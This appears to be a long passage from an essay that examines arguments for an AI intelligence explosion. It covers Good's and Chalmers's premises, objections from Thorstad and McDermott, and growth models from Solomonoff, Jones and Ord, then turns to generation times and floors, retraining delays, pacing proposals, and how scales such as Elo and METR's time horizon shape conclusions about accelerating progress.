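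The second premise relies on an "extendible method", a method that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning probably qualify. Ordinary reproduction does not because, as Chalmers notes, doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation may not qualify either, because even a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. The third premise relies on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent machines are proportionately better at designing intelligent machines.

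The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that improvements can continue forever and still approach a limit if each is much smaller than the last. He also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that the argument requires every machine to be more intelligent than its maker by at least a fixed amount, which excludes shrinking gains. He added that the argument needs extendible methods only for its second premise, where a small extension is enough.

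Chalmers is right on both points, but neither makes the third premise more likely. Excluding shrinking gains by definition leaves open whether anyone will build a long series of machines that fits the definition. Chalmers more or less accepts this, writing that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He regrets that none of his commentators focused on it.

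McDermott also made a more technical argument that there is no extendible method. It assumed that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture which implies that some problems have no efficient general solution even though their answers are easy to check. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that McDermott's definition was too strict, because it required each improved program to solve efficiently every problem of a given size in one of these hard classes. A program could fail that test and still vastly outperform people, which is all an explosion requires. McDermott agreed with them.

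A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument by defining a superteacher as one who surpasses all existing teachers. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the parody goes, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, probably because pupils' brains limit how much any teacher can achieve. The two cases differ because AI designers can change the "brain" as well as the lessons. But the two arguments have the same form, so the form alone can't make Good's conclusion believable.

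As evidence for proportionality, Chalmers says that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also concerns skill at design rather than intelligence, and some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

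### Whether fast growth can last

Thorstad grants that AI might improve quickly for a while, but he disputes the claim that it will keep doing so until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. World population also grew very fast for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. By 2019 the United Nations was projecting that it would level off at around 11 billion.

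Thorstad thinks such growth is so unusual that its advocates need extraordinary evidence. One answer is to defend a more modest claim. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but rapid, safety-relevant self-improvement credible. This is a reasonable answer about risk, but it gives up much of what Good called unquestionable.

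Thorstad's best objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and argues that AI researchers would face the same problem.

AI researchers would also face harder problems as research advances, but there might be far more of them. Rising difficulty prevents an explosion only if it outpaces the growth in research effort, and in a feedback loop each improvement adds to that effort. Whether it adds enough has to be settled by measuring the returns to research. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson offer empirical evidence and a mathematical model in favour of strong growth, but much of their case depends on how they count researchers.

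A commenter on *Rebooting the Singularity* objected to the assumption that doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers, because identical copies would share blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining that a laboratory could duplicate a talented researcher named Ava. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would be fine but expected a company full of them to be a "groupthink factory". Nobody in the exchange had data on large numbers of copies.

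Bottlenecks and physical limits are strong objections to infinite growth but weaker objections to large gains. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of an algorithm can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. If AI research had the same limit, a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

Finally, Thorstad cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling. He challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. The obvious candidate now is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, which has grown at least exponentially in recent years. Whether it meets the challenge depends on whether twice the task length means twice the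 intelligence, and that depends on the scale chosen.

### An equation that fits any history

The reinvestment definition is very close to Good's idea, because it requires thinking to produce better thinkers. It does badly on most of the six questions for a definition. The quantity is intelligence, but neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom gives it a scale. Yudkowsky doesn't hold the inputs fixed, since his AI may buy or steal more hardware. The period is whatever "seems fast relative to human experience". The threshold is k = 1 or constant recalcitrance, but nobody can locate it without a scale for intelligence.

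The most serious problem is the last question, what would count against Bostrom's equation. If progress slows, a supporter can say that recalcitrance rose, and if it speeds up, that recalcitrance fell or effort increased. Nobody measures recalcitrance separately, so anyone can calculate it afterwards by dividing effort by the rate of progress, and the equation will fit. Yudkowsky saw this danger and asked each side to write down its curves and say which ones past observations would rule out.

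A real test would require choosing the measures of capability and effort in advance. Suppose 100 researchers raise a system's algorithmic efficiency from 1 to 2 in a year, so recalcitrance is 100 researcher-years per unit. If recalcitrance stays constant, 200 equally good researchers should raise efficiency from 2 to 4 the next year. If they reach only 3, recalcitrance has doubled, and the prediction that it would stay constant is wrong.

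## Explosion as growth to infinity in finite time

In Bostrom's equation, intelligence reaches infinity on a definite date if recalcitrance falls fast enough. Several researchers have used this as the criterion for an intelligence explosion. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. In Ord's retelling, AI takes over doubling computing speeds. As in Yudkowsky's chip example, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years.

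The original model is a little more complicated. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. The first equation describes how spending adds researchers, and the second describes how the cost of computing falls faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set a at 0.173 so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years.

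At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human field has. With that budget, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, so a hundredfold cut in spending adds only about 17 years. Solving the equations exactly gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier.

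Nearly all the growth comes at the end. With R = 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double and almost ten to grow tenfold, but it passes 100 times its original size about six weeks before its size becomes infinite. Solomonoff guessed that by 2025, 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million in total. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, and someone had worked out how to make the machines intelligent, the model would reach infinity in about 2036. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold by then.

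### One equation for several kinds of growth

The usual way to write such models is:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the quantity that improves, k sets the overall speed, and p is the growth exponent. Doubling A multiplies its rate of improvement by 2^p, so p is the elasticity of that rate with respect to the present level. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, which gives these cases:

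| p | Growth | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to infinity, in first doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 2 | never |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 1.41 | never |
| 1 | exponential | 1 | never |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 0.93 | 14.9 |
| 1.5 | hyperbolic | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 0.5 | 2 |

Ord's retelling of Solomonoff corresponds to p = 2, because each doubling takes half as long as the last. For any p above 1, with A₀ as the starting level, infinity arrives at:

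t* = 1 / (k(p − 1)A₀^(p−1))

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give the same solution, writing φ for p − 1.

Suppose k is 0.5 per year and A starts at 1. After six months, A reaches 1.33 with p = 2 and 1.28 with p = 1, a gap of 4 per cent that would be easy to miss in real data. After 1.9 years, A is 20 with p = 2 and 2.6 with p = 1. Five weeks later, A is infinite with p = 2 and 2.7 with p = 1.

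### Jones's model with machines as the researchers

So far p could be anything. To derive it from facts about research, people who model AI have borrowed an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In its original setting, A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains λ as an allowance for duplication. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of A falls by 29 per cent each time A doubles.

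With a constant number of researchers, p is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential whenever β is above zero. Jones attributes long-run exponential growth to exponential growth in the number of researchers. If that number rises by 10 per cent a year, A eventually grows at λ/β times 10 per cent, or 12 per cent with these values.

The AI version lets A stand for algorithmic efficiency and has AI systems do all the research. The amount of AI labour is then the compute available for running them, C, multiplied by how efficiently they use it:

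L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. Growth reaches infinity in finite time if λ is larger than β.

The steady growth rates help to explain why. When the number of researchers grows by 10 per cent a year, efficiency grows by 12 per cent. But once efficiency determines the number of researchers, that number also grows by 12 per cent, which pushes efficiency growth towards 14.4 per cent, and so on. If λ were smaller than β, each round would lower the growth rate.

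The supply of chips affects only k. Doubling C shortens the time to infinity by about a third when λ = 0.6, but it can't make growth reach infinity in finite time if λ is below β.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p is 1.1. Each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before, so the model reaches infinity in about 15 times the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes nine months, which is roughly the recent pace on one estimate, that is about 11 years. If β is 0.6 instead, the doubling time stays constant and the model never reaches infinity. Whether and when it does therefore depends on the values of λ and β, for which researchers have only rough estimates.

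Papers in this literature use the letter r for different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent, here called p. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses it for λ/β, the returns to research, and calls the exponent γ. The two quantities pass 1 together but otherwise differ. In the example, λ/β is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. Mistaking 1.2 for the exponent would reduce the calculated time to infinity from 15 times the length of the first doubling to less than eight times.

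### What the derivation takes for granted

In the equation L = CA, A is the efficiency of running AI systems, but the usual estimates of algorithmic efficiency concern the compute needed to train them. A method that halves the compute used in training need not halve the compute used to run the resulting system. A model with only one A uses the same value for both efficiencies, though they have improved at broadly similar rates. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of threefold a year for running openly available models and three- to sixfold for training.

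Shah and colleagues point out two other simplifications. Treating thinking as the only input to research ignores the compute that experiments use, so it makes growth look too fast. Holding compute fixed makes growth look too slow, because companies will probably keep adding chips.

Better AI might also speed up chip design or raise the income that pays for research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these feedback loops. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This claim is much broader than the fixed-compute one, and slow growth in software alone would not refute it.

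Full automation may not be necessary either. In a model where machines do a share α of research tasks and the stock of machines grows with the economy, Jones finds that growth explodes once α exceeds β. If β were two-thirds, machines would need to do only a little more than two-thirds of the tasks. But if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the few that still need people hold back the rest, and Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that machines would have to do every task for growth to explode. Jones also notes that computers, lasers and the internet have long been automating parts of research without raising the US growth rate, though he allows that growth might have slowed without them.

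β may also differ between machines and people. Human researchers must spend longer and longer learning what others have already discovered. Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that an AI might escape this burden, though the easy ideas would still be gone.

The most doubtful assumption is that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. With λ = 0.6, ten billion times as many researchers would make progress a million times faster, so they would do a year's work in about half a minute. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test each improvement before starting on the next.

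Trammell therefore adds the tools and methods that allow many researchers to work at once, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If these improve as fast as the supply of research labour, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate for ever.

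Historical estimates of returns to research below 1 still count against an explosion from software alone, but estimates above 1 are therefore no longer enough to predict one. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, to see when extra agents mostly duplicate work. Solomonoff, by contrast, thought that a machine with n times the processing power would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas better than separate people can. In Jones's equation that would mean a λ above 1, which is mathematically possible, but nobody has measured λ for very large groups of AI researchers.

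### When super-exponential growth stays finite

In the growth equation, everything faster than exponential reaches infinity. Ord shows that this comes from using a power of A, and that it isn't true in general. Suppose that the rate of improvement is any function of the present level:

dA/dt = f(A)

Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level gives the time needed to reach infinity:

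t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A reaches infinity at a finite time t* if the integral converges, and never does if it diverges. Ord calls convergence the blow-up condition and adds that f must stay positive as A increases, since otherwise growth would stop. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral converges exactly when p is above 1.

His counterexample is f(A) = A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential.

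Suppose A grows at the rate f(A) = A log A, starting at 2, with time in years. The first doubling takes 0.69 years, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. The doublings keep getting shorter, and the first million take less than 14 years in total, but A is finite at every time. If the rate is instead f(A) = A(log A)², A reaches infinity after 1.44 years.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, describes this difference with terms taken from Aghion and colleagues. In a "Type I" growth explosion, which A log A produces, the growth rate rises without bound over time. A "Type II" explosion reaches infinity in finite time. Defining an explosion as growth to infinity has a serious weakness, because it would exclude the A log A case even though a million doublings in 14 years is surely an explosion in any ordinary sense.

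Ord suggests that growth of this form could happen if each AI researcher's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for example because they learned a little from one another. He admits that the zone between exponential growth and growth to infinity in finite time is narrow in equations like these, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of it. The zone becomes much wider once the model includes the time that each round of improvement takes.

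Defining an explosion as growth to infinity in finite time has the advantage of being less sensitive to the choice of unit than "faster than exponential" is. Switching to a logarithmic scale can't remove the infinity, because if A passes every finite level by some date, so does log A. The definition still fails for scores with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a system answers correctly.

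### Nothing physical becomes infinite

Solomonoff accepted the obvious objection that no computer can be infinitely efficient. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches. Jones likewise considers the case where there is a best possible idea. In that case, his model reaches the maximum level of knowledge in finite time.

Ord replies that a model may be good over a limited range. Exponential growth is a useful model of the early spread of bacteria and many other things, even though they later level off. Hyperbolic growth could similarly describe a period of AI progress before some limit slows it. That period might be short but include an enormous increase in capability.

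This is a fair reply, but it means that the size of the range matters more than the infinity. In the example with p = 1.1 and a first doubling of nine months, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in 5.6 years, compared with 7.5 years if the doubling time stays at nine months. If progress stopped there, the explosion would have saved less than two years. For a millionfold rise, the times are 8.4 and 15 years, a saving of 6.6 years. Someone who predicts hyperbolic growth should therefore say how far they expect it to continue.

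World population shows why this is hard. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years its growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which is the case p = 2. This pattern fit a very long history well, but the 1960 forecast of an infinite population was badly wrong. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such curves into an S-shape well before infinity, and say nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research.

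Nobody can observe infinity, so any test has to use the growth leading up to it. With p = 1.1 and fixed compute, a doubling time of nine months should fall to about 6.4 months after five doublings, which would take a little over three years. A doubling time that stayed at nine months or lengthened would count against this version of the model. A fall would support it but would not show that the trend would continue.

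### More labour or more intelligence

Even if the prediction came true, the result would not quite be the explosion Good described, because A in the version built on Jones's equation is efficiency, and greater efficiency brings more AI researchers but not better ones. Ord's most precise name for this is a "labour explosion".

Ord suggests treating the result as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so when that helped more. This is reasonable if the rest of the model is right. But if λ falls as the workforce grows, or if experiments need more chips, the model may overestimate growth, in which case its result is not a lower bound.

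Aghion, Jones and Jones also apply the growth equation directly to a machine's productivity at cognitive tasks, so that a smarter machine improves its own intelligence faster. This is much closer to what Good had in mind. However, they assume the exponent instead of deriving it from λ and β, and they offer no way to measure cognitive productivity, so the curve could not be checked against data.

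## Generation time and the limits of a finite record

In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, improvement is continuous, so every gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In Good's argument, though, a machine has to exist before it can help design the next one. Ord builds this delay into the mathematics and finds that it makes singular growth much harder to achieve.

The delay is the generation time, and it varies widely between loops. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) in seconds and use the new version immediately. A better pretraining method takes months to have an effect because someone has to train a new model with it. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips, takes decades.

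### Loops of a fixed length

Suppose each loop adds the square of the present level, so that a system at level A moves to A + A². In the continuous version of this rule, with k = 1 per year, a system that starts at level 1 reaches infinity after exactly one year. If each loop takes a year, the result is very different:

| Year | Level | Doubling time during that year's loop (months) |
|---|---|---|
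| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 42 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 10.65 trillion | 0.6 |

The level grows very fast but never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of loops can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This is true even if each loop adds e^A. The level after n loops is then roughly a tower of n exponentials, which is still finite. It is also true if the loops get shorter, as long as they never get shorter than some minimum, even one second. With a one-second minimum, the system can't get ahead of one that makes the same gains in loops that all last a second.

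A doubling time that shrinks towards zero is a sign of super-exponential growth, but it doesn't imply singular growth. In the last column of the table, growing gains drive the doubling time towards zero, although every loop still takes a year. The sixth year contains about 22 doublings and the seventh would contain about 43, but no year contains infinitely many. In Solomonoff's example, by contrast, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

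Real research is smoother than this, since people keep making small improvements between models. Ord shows that the result also holds for smooth growth with a fixed delay, where the current rate of improvement depends on the level some time ago. With a one-year delay, this year's growth depends only on last year's levels. Those were finite, so this year's levels are too, and the same reasoning applies to every later year.

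### When the loops get shorter

Singular growth becomes possible again if the loops shrink towards zero. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Growth in steps reaches infinity in finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps.
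2. The gains add up to infinity, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many loops can finish by any date, so the level is finite at every date. If the gains have a finite total, the level can never rise above its starting point plus that total. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many loops finish by a definite date. Any given level is then passed before that date, because a finite number of loops is enough to pass it.

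Two of Ord's examples show that meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In both, the system starts at level 1 and time is measured in years.

In one system, the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies the level A by 2^A. The first four loops take just over two years and raise the level from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite total, only a finite number of loops can finish in any finite time, so the level never reaches infinity. About 12,000 loops finish in the first ten years, and later decades contain vastly more.

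In the other system, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to the level. These slightly shorter times add up to about 100.6 years, while the gains add up to infinity, though very slowly. The level is about 70 after 50 years, 517 after 100 years, and infinite about seven months later.

Ord concludes that shorter loops drive singular growth and that the gains only have to avoid shrinking too fast. This is right about whether growth reaches infinity, but it would be a poor guide to what matters in practice. The system that never reaches infinity passes every level of practical interest within about two years, while the "singular" one grows slowly for most of a century.

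The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier found much the same threshold for machines that design faster machines. If the first cycle takes two years and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, all the cycles finish within about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that take seconds cover only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting the scaffold around an unchanged model would probably soon run out of improvements. Other loops may be getting longer. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that the time from starting a project to deploying the product will lengthen as the required compute grows.

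If the loops reach a minimum length and each still multiplies the level by the same factor, growth settles into an exponential. Ord therefore considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through four phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the loops get shorter, so the growth rate climbs. This phase is super-exponential.
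3. The loops reach their minimum length, and growth continues as a much faster exponential.
4. The level approaches a ceiling and flattens out.

The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. Silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data and weaknesses in the AI system that started the process may each impose a lower one.

In the earlier made-up case, a 12-month doubling time shrinks by 10 per cent at each doubling, and the level reaches infinity after ten years. Suppose instead that there is a floor: each doubling is one loop, and no loop can take less than a month. The loops then stop shrinking after 24 doublings, about 9.2 years in, when the level is 17 million times its starting value. At ten years it is about 8.6 billion times that value.

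Growth that stays finite can still be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate, even though the shape of the growth curve would not change.

### Retraining from scratch

Training is one step that developers may be unable to shorten indefinitely. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, considers whether retraining would stop progress from accelerating once AI does all the research. The note divides the loop into two steps, finding better software and training a new model with it. Training a leading model took about three months at the time.

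Davidson estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that software has to double in efficiency about five times before software research goes twice as fast. To halve the whole loop, developers must also halve the training time. They can do this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model on half the compute in half the time, instead of training a smarter one. Progress then takes six doublings to become twice as fast, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining matters more if software research would otherwise speed up very quickly. For example, if one doubling were enough without retraining, two would be needed with it.

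Davidson's spreadsheet models give much longer delays. They start when AI has just taken over all the research and is doubling the efficiency of algorithms roughly every month, about ten times the pace of early 2025. These are the months until the models reach infinity:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | Retraining, first run takes 30 days | Retraining, first run takes 100 days |
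|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The 20 per cent figure assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. In the spreadsheet with 100-day runs, full automation arrives before they have shortened them. Forethought's note concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or developers get large gains from improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts and more efficient ways of running a model.

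This is a decent argument that retraining would not prevent a period of accelerating progress, but it is no evidence that the acceleration could continue without limit, because neither calculation includes a minimum training time. One assumes developers can halve the training time repeatedly, and the other treats retraining as a continuous process. Davidson acknowledges that real systems would hit some limit before progress became infinite, and that retraining could cause much longer delays if developers can't split training across enough chips. The 20 per cent figure, however, assumes that software research stops while a model trains, so it overstates the delay.

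Overlapping work of this kind also weakens a minimum wait that governments might impose between generations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable AI model to improve future ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this in a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months in that model, because research continued with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly worse than the new one.

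Delaying a single training run matters even less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days if other research continued. These figures come from a forecasting model and depend on its assumptions, but they illustrate how a minimum wait in every loop could rule out infinity while barely changing the date of superintelligence.

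### What a finite record can show

Whether an infinite series has a finite total depends entirely on how it continues, so changing its first thousand terms doesn't affect the answer. Ord's two conditions and the blow-up condition for continuous growth also depend entirely on how growth continues, so no finite stretch of data can confirm or exclude singular growth on its own.

In the made-up case with a one-month floor, an observer could record 24 loops over more than nine years that perfectly match growth to infinity before the floor shows up. An observer could just as easily make the opposite mistake. In Ord's example with loops of 1/n^1.01 years, the percentage growth rate falls for about the first 60 years, to below 3 per cent a year. Most people would conclude that progress was fizzling out, but the level becomes infinite about 40 years later.

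Measurement error makes it even harder to tell whether growth could be singular. Singular growth is possible if loop times follow 1/n^1.01 but not if they follow 1/n, yet the hundredth loop takes about 3.5 days in the first case and 3.7 days in the second, a difference of about four hours.

Forecasters can get around the problem by assuming a formula. If dA/dt = kA^p holds at every level, measuring a p above 1 over any range is enough to predict that A will become infinite in finite time. But that prediction depends mostly on the assumption that the formula holds at levels nobody has observed.

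In Ord's example, monthly growth rates are 10, 20 and 30 per cent. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the level grows very quickly but is finite at every date. In a smooth version, the growth rate at month t is 0.1t, which adds up to 0.05t² over the first t months. The level is then e^(0.05t²) times its starting value, or about 1,300 times after one year and 3 trillion times after two. Someone who assumed a power law would mistake the rising growth rate for a sign of hyperbolic growth and look for the date when the level becomes infinite.

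Researchers can still test claims about generation times, how short they can get, and growth rates over the range they have observed. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. Counting product releases would not be enough, because a company could split one large yearly release into two smaller ones without changing its research loop. A better measure would be the time from when an AI system starts doing research to when a successor it helped build replaces it.

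The floor is harder to measure, because developers who could shorten their training runs may prefer to use their efficiency gains on smarter models. A company could test for a floor by retraining an old model to the same standard as quickly as possible each year. If algorithms kept improving but the shortest possible run stopped shrinking, that would be good evidence of a floor for pretraining, though other loops might still get faster.

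Ord also treats growth over the observed range as limited evidence for an explosion if doubling the level more than doubles the rate of improvement, and recommends checking whether that relationship is changing. A forecast of loop lengths can be proved wrong much sooner than a forecast of infinity. If someone predicts that a 12-month loop will get 10 per cent shorter each time, the sixth loop should take about seven months, so a sixth loop of 11 months would contradict the prediction.

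## Capability scales and doubling times

Under a simpler definition than growth to infinity, an intelligence explosion is under way if AI capability keeps taking less time to double. Anyone with a few years of data can check this. The definition leaves out part of Good's idea, because doubling times would also shrink if companies just bought chips faster and faster. It also requires a measure of capability on which doubling is meaningful, and two reasonable measures of the same progress can give opposite answers about whether doubling times are shrinking.

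### One chess program on three scales

Ord points out that the Elo rating in chess is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. A player with twice an opponent's strength has odds of 2 to 1 of winning, and a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a program gains 100 points a year on an opponent who never improves, and ignore draws:

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Games won |
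|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The program improves steadily in Elo, exponentially in odds and more and more slowly in games won.

Elo ratings are a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning, which weakens one of Thorstad's arguments, that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess. If each doubling of compute adds 60 Elo points, it multiplies the odds of winning by 1.41, so the odds rise with the square root of compute. Returns still diminish, but much less severely than "linear gains" suggests.

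Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a good scale. Benchmark scores usually put models in the right order but don't show how far apart they are, like the rankings that Carnap contrasted with temperature. A small increase in score could reflect a huge increase in ability. For example, an AI that makes a scientific breakthrough in 1 per cent of its attempts is already transformative, and raising that rate further matters less than reaching it.

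Lewis is probably right that capability has no natural scale. People can still choose a scale in advance and make predictions on it, as long as they don't present the result as a fact about capability in general.

### Infinite on one scale, 100 per cent on another

The logarithm of a super-exponentially growing quantity can grow more slowly than an exponential. In the earlier example, where the monthly growth rate rises by ten percentage points every month, the level after t months is e^(0.05t²) times its starting value. The logarithm of that multiple is 0.05t², which grows more slowly than any exponential. Singular growth remains singular after taking logarithms, so Ord concludes that the choice between a measure and its logarithm doesn't matter when testing for it.

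No finite record can confirm singular growth, which limits its use in a testable definition. People can observe a shrinking doubling time, but it depends on the scale used to measure capability.

Some changes of scale remove an infinity. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. Suppose an AI system gets 90 per cent of its tasks right, and its accuracy rises by one percentage point a month. At first it fails once every 10 tasks on average. After five months it fails once every 20 tasks, after nine months once every 100, and after ten months it never fails. The average number of tasks between failures follows the equation for hyperbolic growth with p = 2 exactly, and it reaches infinity in month ten. On the accuracy scale, the same improvement is a linear rise from 90 to 100 per cent.

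Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the equations first seemed to give an infinity. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates. Ord thinks the most widely used measure of AI progress, METR's time horizon, has a similar weakness. An infinite horizon would mean that a system never fails at the kinds of task tested, but it might still be uncreative or slow to learn from new examples.

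### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's test suite in early 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the answers. METR hires skilled professionals and times them on the tasks, usually with about four attempts per task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measured time for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

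Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person t minutes, and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. The left side is zero when p is 50 per cent, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. For instance, if b is 0.6 and the horizon is an hour, the model should succeed at 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and 14 per cent of eight-hour ones.

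METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would be quicker. A 50 per cent horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the success rate on a particular task can be very different. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

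*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. METR also fitted different curves to the horizons of models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola.

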